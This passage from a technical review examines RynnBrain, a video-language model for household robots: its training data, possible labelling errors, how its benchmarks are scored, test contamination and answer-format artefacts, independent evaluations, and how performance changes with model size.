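For grasps, the table may count images instead of samples. DAMO processed about 995,000 images from Grasp-Anything, close to the table's 1.00 million, and some images provided more than one sample. The difference for counting could be due to rounding. For areas and affordance points, the table includes almost 900,000 samples that the text does not account for.

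With the amounts from the text, the total would be about 19.2 million instead of 19.89 million. The introduction to the same technical report gives a total of more than 20 million. These differences hardly change the overall picture, and the number of hand-annotated video samples is small whichever figures are used. But because of the differences, nobody could reproduce the exact mixture from the published description.

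### Which data can other researchers use?

Other researchers can get much of the data from the original public collections, which supplied about three quarters of the samples. They would still have to repeat DAMO's filtering and convert the answers to its format.

Alibaba DAMO Academy does not appear to have released its own training sets, such as RynnBrain-Object, RynnBrain-Spatial and RynnBrain-Trajectory. Dang and colleagues do not list them among the public material. Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement directs users to Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope for the models. For RynnBrain 1.1, DAMO offers the models, eight example notebooks and a link to its training software, RynnScale, but the model's description page lists no training data.

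DAMO names its labelling tools and describes the main steps, so researchers could use the same tools on their own videos. This would give them similar data, but they could not check DAMO's labels for mistakes or retrain the model without one of DAMO's own datasets to measure what it had contributed.

### How labelling errors could reach RynnBrain

If Qwen2.5-VL leaves a small key off its list of objects, the detector doesn't search for it and the model gets no question about it. Human reviewers check the finished questions, so they won't notice that one is missing. The data therefore probably favour large, common objects, although the RynnEC team removed some of the most frequent types to reduce this bias.

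Tracking objects through the video can cause different mistakes. If SAM2 loses a chair and later treats it as a new one, both copies still fit within the limit of two objects per type. The software could then generate a question about the distance between the two chairs and store an answer close to zero. RynnBrain would learn from this to ignore the visual evidence that there is only one chair.

Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL describes clear glass jars as glass 90% of the time and as plastic the other 10%, at random. A model trained on these answers minimizes its average loss by giving "glass" a probability of 90%, so its most probable answer is still correct. But if Qwen2.5-VL calls frosted glass jars plastic 80% of the time, RynnBrain learns to call them plastic too, and more samples from Qwen2.5-VL would only reinforce the mistake.

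RynnBrain's base model, Qwen3-VL, could make this worse, because the Qwen Team had already used Qwen2.5-VL and Grounding DINO to label some of its data. If those tools overlook certain objects or confuse certain materials, Qwen3-VL may have learned the same errors before DAMO's training began.

Human reviewers can easily catch visible mistakes, such as a blue mug labelled red, but they can hardly tell from a video whether two objects are 1.02 or 1.12 metres apart. Dang and colleagues mention manual checks for the questions about objects and counting, but not for the automatically calculated distances. They also do not report how many wrong labels remained after filtering.

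Li and colleagues are more open about this problem in RynnBrain 1.1. Most of the 3D boxes in its real-world images came from software that estimates depth from a single picture, and the researchers acknowledge that errors remain. People checked 374,000 of these boxes, and an automatic process selected another 888,000. To offset the errors, they added about 1.85 million computer-generated images with exact positions. These images show only 928 different objects, so they can teach the model accurate geometry but not the variety of things in a home.

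For the new contact points, Li and colleagues also discarded pictures in which the object was partly hidden or the grasp was not clearly visible. The labels for these pictures would have been correct, because the grasp positions came from a simulation. But the model would have had to guess the positions, and training on many such samples could teach it to give exact coordinates for things that aren't clearly visible.

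## How well does RynnBrain understand and locate things, and how far can the scores be trusted?

In DAMO's own tests, RynnBrain-8B is much better than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, at answering questions about household video and finding things in it. It also improved on most public tests of spatial understanding. Other research groups report smaller gains, roughly three to seven points, at pointing to things in single pictures. They also report tests on which RynnBrain did far worse than Qwen3-VL, often, it seems, because of the answer format.

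### What RynnBrain-Bench tests

Dang and colleagues made RynnBrain-Bench because they found that existing tests mostly covered static scenes or pointing within a single frame. It has 3,616 clips of household video and 12,000 open-ended questions on 21 abilities, in four parts:

| Part | What the model has to do | How DAMO scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Object cognition | Describe an object marked by a frame and a box, or count objects | GPT-4o grades the answer from 0 to 1 |
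| Spatial cognition | Judge distances, sizes, positions, directions and turns | Closeness to the correct number, or a grade from GPT-4o |
| Grounding | Find an object and draw a box around it | Right or wrong |
| Pointing | Mark an area, an affordance point or a trajectory | Share of points inside the area, or closeness to the correct points |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores answers to some questions as either 0 or 1 and can give partial credit on others in steps of 0.2.

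DAMO filmed the test videos itself and produced the questions in much the same way as its training data, with several rounds of human checks. Dang and colleagues do not say whether they used separate homes for the test. Even if the homes were separate, RynnBrain, unlike its competitors, was trained on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style about the same kind of video.

DAMO scores distances and other numerical answers by mean relative accuracy. In its usual form, this measure compares the answer's relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of limits that the error stays under. If the correct distance is 1.02 metres and the model answers 1.12, the error is 9.8%, which is under every limit except 5%, so the answer scores 0.9.

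This tolerance also reduces the effect of errors in the reference answers, which come from 3D reconstructions that can be slightly too large or too small. If a reconstruction made a room 10% too large, a model that gave the true distance would still score 0.9. RynnBrain may have learned some of the same errors from its training data, but errors of this size could explain only a small part of its lead.

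### Scoring one grounding question

In the beige ceramic mug example, the correct answer is a box in frame 3 with corners at (460, 710) and (520, 820). DAMO counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.5. IoU, which is also used for grasp rectangles, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The true box is 60 units wide and 110 units high, so its area is 6,600. Suppose the model chooses frame 3 and draws a box of the same size, but 10 units too far right and 10 too low. The two boxes share an area of 50 × 100 = 5,000, which gives

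IoU = 5,000 / (6,600 + 6,600 − 5,000) = 0.61,

and the answer scores 1. If the box is off by 20 units in both directions, the shared area shrinks to 3,600 and the IoU to 0.375, so the answer scores 0. In a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, that is an error of only 26 pixels across and 14 down. The same error on a refrigerator 300 units wide and 700 high would give an IoU of 0.83.

A frame without the mug also scores 0, while in any other frame that shows it, DAMO uses the true box for that frame.

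RynnBrain-8B's grounding score of 81.6 therefore means that it found the object, with a reasonably good box, in about four out of five questions. Dang and colleagues do not report how many failures came from choosing the wrong frame and how many from placing the box badly. The difference matters for a robot because software can refine a loose box but can do little with the wrong frame.

### RynnBrain-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on DAMO's tests

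RynnBrain-8B beat its base model in every part of RynnBrain-Bench, though by very different amounts:

| Part of RynnBrain-Bench | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object cognition | 41.8 | 71.2 | 29.4 |
| Spatial cognition | 35.0 | 59.9 | 24.9 |
| Grounding | 62.8 | 81.6 | 18.8 |
| Areas | 30.0 | 56.2 | 26.2 |
| Affordance points | 82.9 | 90.4 | 7.5 |
| Trajectories | 63.4 | 64.5 | 1.1 |

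The largest gain is on questions about objects, such as their colour, material or use. Qwen3-VL-8B gets most of these questions wrong, although it is a strong general model and can probably recognise a wooden chair. The user identifies the object by a frame number and a box. Qwen3-VL presumably had little training in this notation for video, whereas RynnBrain had more than a million training samples on objects. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from understanding which object the question is about.

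This improvement is still useful, since a robot's software may need to query RynnBrain about one of six similar chairs. But the improvement doesn't show that RynnBrain recognises materials or colours better than its base model does.

### Public tests with related training data

DAMO also ran the two models on public tests. For several of them, the training mixture contains data with the same name, from the same source or from some of the same researchers:

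| Test | Related training data | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | EgoTaskQA | 57.8 | 72.5 | 14.7 |
| Open-X VQA | Robo2VLM | 59.8 | 74.0 | 14.2 |
| VSI-Bench | VSI-590K | 60.3 | 71.0 | 10.7 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | ShareRobot | 37.0 | 44.7 | 7.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | RefSpatial | 53.4 | 59.2 | 5.8 |
| QAEgo4D | QAEgo4D | 44.0 | 43.9 | −0.1 |

EgoTaskQA tests whether a model understands what people are doing in first-person video, and Open-X VQA has questions about recordings of robots. Dang and colleagues cite the Robo2VLM paper as the source of Open-X VQA and also trained on Robo2VLM data. The link between test and training data is looser for VSI-Bench. Some of its creators later published VSI-590K, a training set for the same kind of question.

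ShareRobot also has a trajectory test, which measures the distance between the predicted and correct paths, so lower is better. RynnBrain-8B improved the score slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35.

Public collections usually keep some questions for testing, and it is normal to train on the rest, so the use of related data does not mean that DAMO trained on the test questions. But a model trained on a collection also learns its typical wording, scenes and answer conventions, so the test is a weaker guide to how the model will do in an unfamiliar home.

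Dang and colleagues do not describe any check for test items in their training data. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026), which presents a rival model for robots, reports that its developers removed training items that duplicated the tests.

### Public tests without an obvious match

On four other tests of spatial understanding, none of the training collections has an obvious connection to the test:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Gain |
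|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | Working out a scene from a few views | 36.0 | 56.6 | 20.6 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial relations and free space | 58.2 | 73.1 | 14.9 |
| MMSI | Combining several images | 29.6 | 39.6 | 10.0 |
| ERQA | Reasoning about robot tasks | 44.8 | 46.8 | 2.0 |

These are the best evidence in DAMO's results that RynnBrain learned something general about space. MindCube and MMSI matter most because they test whether a model can relate several views of a scene, which a robot has to do when it looks away from a table and back.

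The two-point gain on ERQA is too small to be strong evidence of improvement. The test has 400 questions, so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers. If a model has a 46% chance of getting each question right, its score would typically vary by about 2.5 points from one set of 400 questions to another.

The MindCube result may also partly reflect RynnBrain's training data, which include 800,000 samples from SenseNova-SI, a project on spatial understanding that has its own models. In tests by Li and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter SenseNova-SI1.5 scored 92.1 on MindCube. Apart from RynnBrain 1.1, no other model of similar size scored above 57.0. SenseNova's data could therefore contain questions very much like MindCube's. But a smaller, earlier SenseNova model scored only 41.8, so the data alone don't guarantee a high score.

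RynnBrain's gains were not clearly larger on tests with related training data, as they should have been if that data explained most of its progress. The average gain is 8.8 points for the six tests with related data and 11.9 for the four without. The second average falls to 8.0 if it includes EgoTextVQA, which has no obvious match in the training data and on which RynnBrain got worse. These averages are rough because the tests are few and their questions differ so much, but they count against the suspicion that RynnBrain only learned to pass particular tests.

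### What did not improve

DAMO's most awkward result is on QAEgo4D, which tests memory for first-person video, one of the two main focuses of DAMO's training. RynnBrain-8B scored 43.9 and its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 44.0, even though DAMO had trained on QAEgo4D data. The 30B-A3B model scored 47.3 both before and after DAMO's training.

RynnBrain-Bench, where RynnBrain did much better, also requires the model to use earlier frames. The two results are compatible if DAMO's training mainly taught RynnBrain to locate and describe things in fairly short household clips, and did little to help it remember events in other people's recordings. Either way, the results give no reason to expect better memory in general.

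The score on EgoTextVQA fell from 38.9 to 31.6, despite the extra training in reading text. RealWorldQA, a test of general questions about photos of everyday scenes, fell from 71.5 to 67.3, and ChartQA, which tests reading charts, fell from 89.6 to 86.5. Most other general scores changed by less than a point. A small loss on charts is acceptable in a robot model, but the losses on scene text and everyday scenes affect abilities a robot needs.

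### Which part of the training helped?

The comparison with Qwen3-VL shows the combined effect of DAMO's changes but can't show which ones mattered, because DAMO made them together. It added public datasets about space and robots, its own household data, a new notation for frames and a loss that gives short answers more weight.

Researchers usually separate such effects with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one component and compare the results. Dang and colleagues report no ablation of the data for the base models, so the gain of 10.7 points on VSI-Bench could come mostly from VSI-590K, which is publicly available, or from the distance questions that DAMO made from its own videos. Knowing which would help another team decide whether to film 200 homes.

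*ACE-Brain-0.7* includes an experiment of this kind. Its team trained Qwen3.5-9B on a quarter of its questions about tasks, once with first-person video and once without. The average over six tests was 74.6 with the video and 71.6 without. More than three quarters of the difference came from EgoPlan-Bench, which also uses first-person video. The score on that test was 58.7 without the video and 72.7 with it. On each of the other five tests, the two versions scored within 1.6 points of each other. The version with video also received more training steps, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it shows that a large body of data can have a narrow benefit.

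Two more training runs would reveal a lot about where RynnBrain's gains come from. One would leave out all of DAMO's own data. The other would train Qwen3-VL on only a few thousand examples of the frame and coordinate format, enough to teach it how to answer but not much about homes. If the second model scored close to RynnBrain on RynnBrain-Bench, most of RynnBrain's gain on that benchmark would be due to learning the format.

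### Why did some rivals score zero?

RoboBrain 2.0-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.0 on the grounding part of RynnBrain-Bench. A model that placed boxes poorly would still get some right, especially around large objects such as beds, so a score of zero suggests a problem with the format of the answers.

RoboBrain's other scores support this. The same 32B model scored 45.3 for areas and 76.1 for affordance points, tasks that also require choosing a suitable frame and giving coordinates in it. The smaller RoboBrain 2.0-7B scored 18.6 on grounding. It would be strange if the larger model could find the right frame when asked for a point but never when asked for a box.

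A model might give box coordinates in pixels instead of on the scale from 0 to 1000, give a corner and a size instead of two corners, or put the frame number where the scoring software doesn't look for it. Dang and colleagues don't report how many answers their software failed to read, which would be the simplest way to check for such errors.

The problem also affects comparisons in the July report. Qwen3.5-9B, the base model for RynnBrain 1.1-9B, scored 33.0 on grounding, barely half of what the older Qwen3-VL-8B had scored. Yet *ACE-Brain-0.7* reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, 90.0 against 88.9, on RefCOCOg, a test of drawing boxes in single photographs. So it can draw boxes, and its low score on DAMO's test probably reflects the choice of frame or the format. If so, RynnBrain 1.1-9B's 52-point lead over its base model is a poor measure of how much better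 it sees.

Some scores on multiple-choice tests raise the same doubt. In February, DAMO listed GPT-5.2 at 61.7 on MindCube and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.3. In July, it listed their successors, GPT 5.4 at 10.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 21.0. Both companies' models are very unlikely to have lost most of their spatial ability within a few months. Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.4 on MMSI, where guessing among four options would give about 25. A model that scores well below chance is usually giving answers that the scoring software can't match to an option, or reaching its output limit before it answers.

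This makes the size of RynnBrain's lead over some competitors unreliable, though it doesn't make RynnBrain's own scores wrong. The comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, which evidently could follow the format most of the time, is more informative than the comparison with models that scored near zero.

### A generous score for affordance points

For affordance points, DAMO's formula is

score = exp(−d),

where d is the distance from the predicted point to the nearest correct one, averaged over the predicted points if there are several. For the rewards in its reinforcement learning, DAMO scales coordinates to run from 0 to 1, and it must have done the same here. On the scale from 0 to 1000, a miss of only 10 units would give exp(−10), or practically zero, and no model could average 90.

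With coordinates from 0 to 1, even a large miss still gets a high score:

| Horizontal miss, as a share of the frame's width | In a frame 1280 pixels wide | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 pixels | 98.0 |
| 5% | 64 pixels | 95.1 |
| 10% | 128 pixels | 90.5 |
| 20% | 256 pixels | 81.9 |
| 50% | 640 pixels | 60.7 |

An answer 128 pixels to the side of a light switch would score 90.5, even though a robot that pressed there would hit the wall. A program that chose a suitable frame and always pointed at its centre would average about 69 if the correct points were spread evenly over the frames.

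The formula gives good and mediocre models similar scores, which can hide progress as well as errors. If RynnBrain-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B always chose a suitable frame, their scores of 90.4 and 82.9 would correspond to typical misses of about 10% and 19% of the frame. RynnBrain-8B's error would be almost 50% smaller, though its score is only 7.5 points higher.

But a wrong frame scores zero, so the same average can arise in other ways. A model that chose a suitable frame 95% of the time and then missed by 5% would also get about 90.4. On a robot, that model would occasionally reach for something in the wrong place, whereas a model that always chose a suitable frame but missed by more would need help with aiming. A more useful measure would be how often the point falls on the handle or button itself.

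DAMO's trajectory score has a similar form, but uses the discrete Fréchet distance. Suppose a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at its own pace and without turning back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. It takes the order of the points into account, so a path from the rack to the chopsticks doesn't match one from the chopsticks to the rack. DAMO spaces 15 points evenly along each path before it compares them, and computes

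score = exp(−λ × distance).

Dang and colleagues don't give the value of λ in their trajectory score, so readers can't convert RynnBrain-8B's 64.5 into a distance in the picture. A higher λ would lower every score and change the gaps between models, even if their paths stayed the same.

### Gemini 3 Pro's score changed between the reports

DAMO's February and July reports both give scores for Gemini 3 Pro on RynnBrain-Bench. Three of them changed and three did not:

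| Part of RynnBrain-Bench | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Object cognition | 44.6 | 58.4 |
| Spatial cognition | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Grounding | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| Areas | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Affordance points | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Trajectories | 72.0 | 72.0 |

DAMO apparently ran Gemini again on the first three parts and copied the old scores for the others. Li and colleagues do not explain the change. Google may have updated Gemini. DAMO may also have used a different prompt or setting, or improved how its software reads the answers. GPT-4o's grading could have changed too, but it is not used for the grounding score.

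Most of the other February models, including RynnBrain-8B, have the same object score in both reports. If the grading or the prompts improved, those scores don't reflect it, and the July table mixes results from two procedures.

RynnBrain-8B leads Gemini on objects by 26.6 points using Gemini's February score and by 12.8 using its July score. RynnBrain is ahead either way, but the same Gemini model scored almost 14 points higher in the July report, so the test can't support fine distinctions between models. Gemini beats RynnBrain-8B by 5.3 points on areas and 7.5 on trajectories, which is easy to overlook among RynnBrain's wins on DAMO's own test.

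### Results from other groups

Several groups published scores for RynnBrain during 2026, nearly always to compare it with a model of their own. The fullest comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B is in *ACE-Brain-0.7*, from November:

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial | 62.7 | 70.0 | +7.3 |
| Where2Place | 62.6 | 68.0 | +5.4 |
| RoboAfford | 74.8 | 79.3 | +4.5 |
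| PointArena | 61.8 | 65.6 | +3.8 |
| RefSpatial | 54.2 | 56.7 | +2.5 |
| ShareRobot | 35.8 | 15.5 | −20.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 88.9 | 66.5 | −22.4 |
| PixMo-Count | 86.4 | 11.7 | −74.7 |

The first five mainly test pointing to objects, parts or free space, and RynnBrain beat its base model on all of them. DAMO trained on data from RoboAfford and RefSpatial but, as far as its list shows, not from RoboSpatial, Where2Place or PointArena. The average gain on those three tests is 5.5 points, a modest but believable estimate of what DAMO's training added to pointing in single pictures. The estimate comes from people with no reason to favor RynnBrain.

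The low scores need a different explanation. PixMo-Count tests counting, and DAMO gave RynnBrain extra training in counting, so the drop from 86% to 12% is unlikely to mean that the model lost the ability to count to seven. More likely, RynnBrain answered in a form that the test's software didn't accept. When DAMO ran the ShareRobot test of affordance points, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.0 and RynnBrain-8B scored 44.7. In the rival team's table, Qwen3-VL's score is almost the same, but RynnBrain's is 29 points lower. DAMO had used larger images for this test, and presumably requests like those in its training data.

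The 22-point fall on RefCOCOg is harder to dismiss, because drawing a box around a described object is central to what RynnBrain does. DAMO even used this collection in training, although it listed it under understanding objects, not locating them. The fall could be another format problem, or RynnBrain may have become less precise on everyday photographs like those in RefCOCOg. The successor doesn't seem to have this weakness. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), which also presents a rival model, reports scores of 89.5 and 81.6 for RynnBrain 1.1-9B on two parts of the closely related RefCOCO test, the highest in its table.

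Qwen3-VL's scores can vary just as much. *Anvil* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two 8B models on seven public tests, and RynnBrain averaged 63.2 to Qwen3-VL's 61.7. Two pointing tests strongly affect this average in opposite directions. RynnBrain led 67.0 to 34.3 on Where2Place but trailed 11.7 to 46.3 on VABench-Point. On the other five tests, its average lead is about 2.6 points.

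RynnBrain scores nearly the same on Where2Place in the two studies, but Qwen3-VL-8B scores 34.3 in one and 62.6 in the other. DAMO's training therefore appears to have added either 33 points or 5, depending on which study's base-model score is used. The 5-point gain seems more plausible, because testing errors are more likely to lower a model's score than to raise it.

By contrast, the weak result on VABench-Point has appeared twice. In *ME-Brain-1.0*, RynnBrain 1.1-9B scored 20.3 on it, while most other models scored around 60 or more. RynnBrain scored 87.6 on the benchmark's visual part, close to the best.

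Some of these figures are not independent checks on DAMO's results. Ruan and colleagues mark RynnBrain's scores on RefSpatial and ERQA as taken from published results, and several scores in *ME-Brain-1.0* are identical to DAMO's.

### A test in which RynnBrain did badly

The most critical outside result comes from *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 80 model variants on 6,661 hand-annotated questions about locating things for robots. RynnBrain-8B scored 22.3 out of 100 and RynnBrain-2B 12.1. Qwen3-VL-2B, the model DAMO trained to make RynnBrain-2B, scored 32.5.

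EPIC-Bench requires answers in JSON, with a list of boxes and, for many questions, the number of matching objects. This format suits RynnBrain badly. EPIC-Bench requires boxes around the floor, but DAMO trained RynnBrain to mark free areas with points. RynnBrain-2B scored 0.0 on this task, while Qwen3-VL-2B scored 37.6. EPIC-Bench also requires a box around the part of an object that a robot should use, but RynnBrain learned to give a single point, and the 8B model scored 0.1. These near-zero scores seem similar to those of RynnBrain's rivals on DAMO's test and should be read with the same caution.

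Shan and colleagues tried to be fair about formats. Their software accepts small errors in the JSON and can read coordinates in pixels or on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 1000. They also tried three styles of prompt on 11 models, and the average score changed by only about a point. But RynnBrain wasn't among those 11, and an individual model's score could change much more. Pelican-VL-72B fell from 35.8 to 24.4 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Some of the EPIC-Bench researchers had also worked on Pelican-VL.

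The answer format can't easily explain all of the low scores. Questions that identify an object by its type, colour, shape or material are answered with a box, as in RynnBrain's own training, yet RynnBrain-8B scored 28.3 on them while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 38.4. Part of the difficulty is that a description may match several objects or none, and the model has to give the right number of boxes. RynnBrain's training examples for finding objects each have one correct box, and its format has no "not found" answer. This is a weakness of the model as well as of the format.

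Shan and colleagues conclude that models made for robots are not clearly better than general models at locating things, and that some are worse at following instructions. They suggest that training for other goals may have caused this. That explanation would fit RynnBrain, which was trained on millions of examples in a small set of answer formats.

RynnBrain 1.1 also shows both gains and sharp losses. *ACE-Brain-0.7* reports that the 9B model beat Qwen3.5-9B on four of six understanding tests, by up to 7.3 points, but lost by 15.6 points on RoboBench, so its average was slightly lower, at 56.2 against 57.1.

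These outside tests barely measure the ability that most distinguishes RynnBrain from earlier models, finding the right frame in a video, because their location questions mostly use single pictures. In the closest task, from EPIC-Bench, the model is given an object marked in one picture and has to find it in another taken from a different position. RynnBrain-8B scored 15.0 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 28.6, again with answers in JSON. The strong results for video still come only from DAMO's test. Since DAMO has published that test, other groups could repeat it, count the unreadable answers and report frame errors separately from location errors.

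Until someone does, developers using RynnBrain should keep to DAMO's prompt wording and answer formats, and test the model on video from their own robot. A prompt change that would hardly affect Qwen3-VL may make RynnBrain's answers unusable.

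## How much does model size matter?

A larger RynnBrain is clearly better at combining several views of a scene, but only slightly better at finding things in household video. On DAMO's own tests, the 2B model averages within three points of the 30B-A3B model, with about a fifteenth of the parameters. Size matters a great deal for the hardware, though, because a robot has to either carry a computer that can run the model or send its video to one elsewhere.

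### Dense models and mixtures of experts

RynnBrain-2B and RynnBrain-8B are dense models, in which every token passes through practically all of the language model's parameters. RynnBrain-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers still has an attention part that all tokens share, but the single large network that would normally follow it is replaced by many smaller ones, the experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The result is

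output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x),

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ is a weight based on the expert's score. The sum runs over the chosen experts only, so the others cost no computation for that token.

According to Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *FW Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, the base model of the largest RynnBrain 1.1 has 256 experts, of which the router chooses eight for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. A token therefore uses less than 4% of the experts but about 8% of all parameters, because it also goes through the attention parts.

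The computer still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the router sends different tokens to different ones. If the router chose experts at random, the chance that a given expert would go unused across the 300 tokens of a single video frame would be less than 1 in 10,000.

### What each size needs

Alibaba DAMO Academy's example code loads the models at two bytes per parameter, so the storage in gigabytes is twice the number of parameters in billions. The sizes in the models' names are approximate. Alibaba DAMO Academy lists RynnBrain-8B at 9 billion parameters, *RynnBrain1.1 2B* (2026), a page from the hosting company Featherless, gives 2.3 billion for the small 1.1 model, and Hugging Face counts 125 billion in the base model of the largest one. The table uses the number in the name for the other models.

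| Model | Parameters | Storage | Parameters used per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 2 billion | 4 GB | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| RynnBrain-8B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 billion | 18 billion |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 60 GB | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 2.3 billion | 4.6 GB | 2.3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 billion | 18 billion |
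| RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | 125 billion | 250 GB | 10 billion | 20 billion |

The last column counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take substantial computation in long videos.

RynnBrain-30B-A3B needs more than three times the memory of the 8B model but only a third of the computation per token, so it can write answers faster. For each new token, the processor has to read the parameters in use from memory, about 18 GB for the 8B model and 6 GB for the 30B-A3B. On hardware that reads 1,000 GB per second, a 20-token answer would take at least 0.36 seconds with the 8B model and 0.12 seconds with the 30B-A3B.

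But the larger model has to fit in memory. Li and colleagues ran their robot controllers on a GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 8B model would leave about 6 GB of that for intermediate results, while the 30B-A3B would not fit. Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, as NVIDIA did with the largest base model in *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-NVFP4* (2026). At four bits per parameter, that model's 125 billion parameters would still take up more than 60 GB, and the rounding can reduce accuracy.

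### The three sizes of the first RynnBrain

Dang and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same data, so their scores give a fairly direct comparison:

| Test | 2B | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 50.1 | 56.6 | 63.4 |
| Cornell-Grasp | 20.9 | 26.6 | 33.6 |
| Open-X VQA | 71.0 | 74.0 | 83.4 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 52.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| VSI-Bench | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| RynnBrain-Bench, objects in video | 79.1 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
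| RynnBrain-Bench, affordance points | 89.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| RynnBrain-Bench, trajectories | 66.6 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| Average of eight general tests | 71.9 | 78.7 | 79.2 |

The benefit of size is clearest on MindCube, which requires the model to work out a scene from a few views. Between the 8B and 30B-A3B versions, RynnBrain improved by 6.8 points and Qwen3-VL by only 3.0, so the larger model seems to have benefited more from DAMO's training. On Open-X VQA and Cornell-Grasp, Qwen3-VL gained more than RynnBrain from the same increase in size, so RynnBrain's gains there probably came from its base model.

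On DAMO's trajectory test, by contrast, a model fifteen times as large scored only 0.2 points higher. All three sizes had the same 6,000 trajectory samples from video, and extra parameters can't make up for missing examples. The models' affordance points hardly improved with size either. The generous scoring formula makes the improvement look slightly smaller than it is, but if the models always chose a suitable frame, the typical miss would still shrink only from about 11% of the frame to 10%.

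RynnBrain-2B also beat the unmodified Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on all six parts of RynnBrain-Bench, by 28 points on answering questions about objects and by 2.7 points on finding them. Training evidently matters more than size for requests like those in DAMO's training data, but that may not hold for unfamiliar ones. On EPIC-Bench, which uses different answer formats, RynnBrain-8B scored almost twice as high as RynnBrain-2B, though both did badly.

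The 30B-A3B model differs from the 8B model in design as well as size, with more parameters in total but fewer used per token. This may be why the results are mixed. The larger model did no better on RefSpatial-Bench and scored 3.1 points lower on RoboSpatial. Comparing the 2B and 8B models isolates the effect of size better, since both are dense, but the 8B model also has a larger vision encoder. DAMO reports one training run per size, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

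### The larger study in RynnBrain 1.1

Li and colleagues made size a main subject of the July report. They trained models of 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B and compared each with the Qwen3.5 model it started from:

| Test | RynnBrain 1.1: 2B | 9B | 122B-A10B | Qwen3.5: 2B | 9B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench | 58.5 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 30.0 | 37.3 | 69.3 |
| MMSI | 40.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
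| MindCube | 61.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.8 |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 62.0 |
| VSI-Bench | 72.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 44.1 | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| RynnBrain-Bench, objects in video | 84.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 66.6 |
| RynnBrain-Bench, trajectories | 68.8 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 62.8 |

RynnBrain again improved most at relating several views and at pointing to things described by their position. Its score on RefSpatial-Bench rose by more than 20 points from the smallest model to the largest. Its scores on VSI-Bench and trajectories barely changed between 9B and 122B-A10B, although the larger model takes about 14 times as much storage.

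Much of the progress on RefSpatial-Bench may come from the base model. RynnBrain led Qwen3.5 by about 29 points at 2B and 30 at 9B but only 10 at 122B-A10B, because the largest Qwen3.5 was good at this kind of pointing without DAMO's training. On ERQA, which tests reasoning about robot tasks, the largest RynnBrain scored 7.7 points below its base model, or 31 fewer correct answers out of 400. Li and colleagues do not mark Qwen3.5's score of 62.0 as their own measurement, so different test settings may explain part of that gap.

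The training data also varied with size. The 2B and 9B models were trained on millions of images with three-dimensional boxes, but the 122B-A10B model was not. The study therefore compares models that differ in design and data as well as size, although the training method was the same.

### Does Qwen3.5 get worse at spatial reasoning as it grows?

In the table, Qwen3.5's MMSI score falls from 28.3 to 13.4 to 9.2 as the model grows. Li and colleagues call this "negative scaling". On tests they call reasoning-intensive, they report that RynnBrain's average rose by 38.6% from the smallest model to the largest, while Qwen3.5's fell by 39.2%. They conclude that models need explicit embodied training to learn to reason across views and over time, and that greater size alone is not enough. They suggest that Qwen3.5's scores may fall because a larger model's stronger expectations from language override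 weak evidence from the images, which makes it more confident and less accurate.

Both percentages match the average of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube. For Qwen3.5, the calculation is

(28.3 + 37.5) / 2 = 32.9 at 2B,

(9.2 + 30.8) / 2 = 20.0 at 122B-A10B,

and almost three quarters of the fall comes from MMSI. On VSI-Bench, which also requires a model to combine views from video, Qwen3.5 improved by 22.5 points.

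*MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions with four options each, so someone who guessed every answer would almost never get fewer than 210 right. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got 92 right, so poor spatial reasoning can't be the only reason for its low score.

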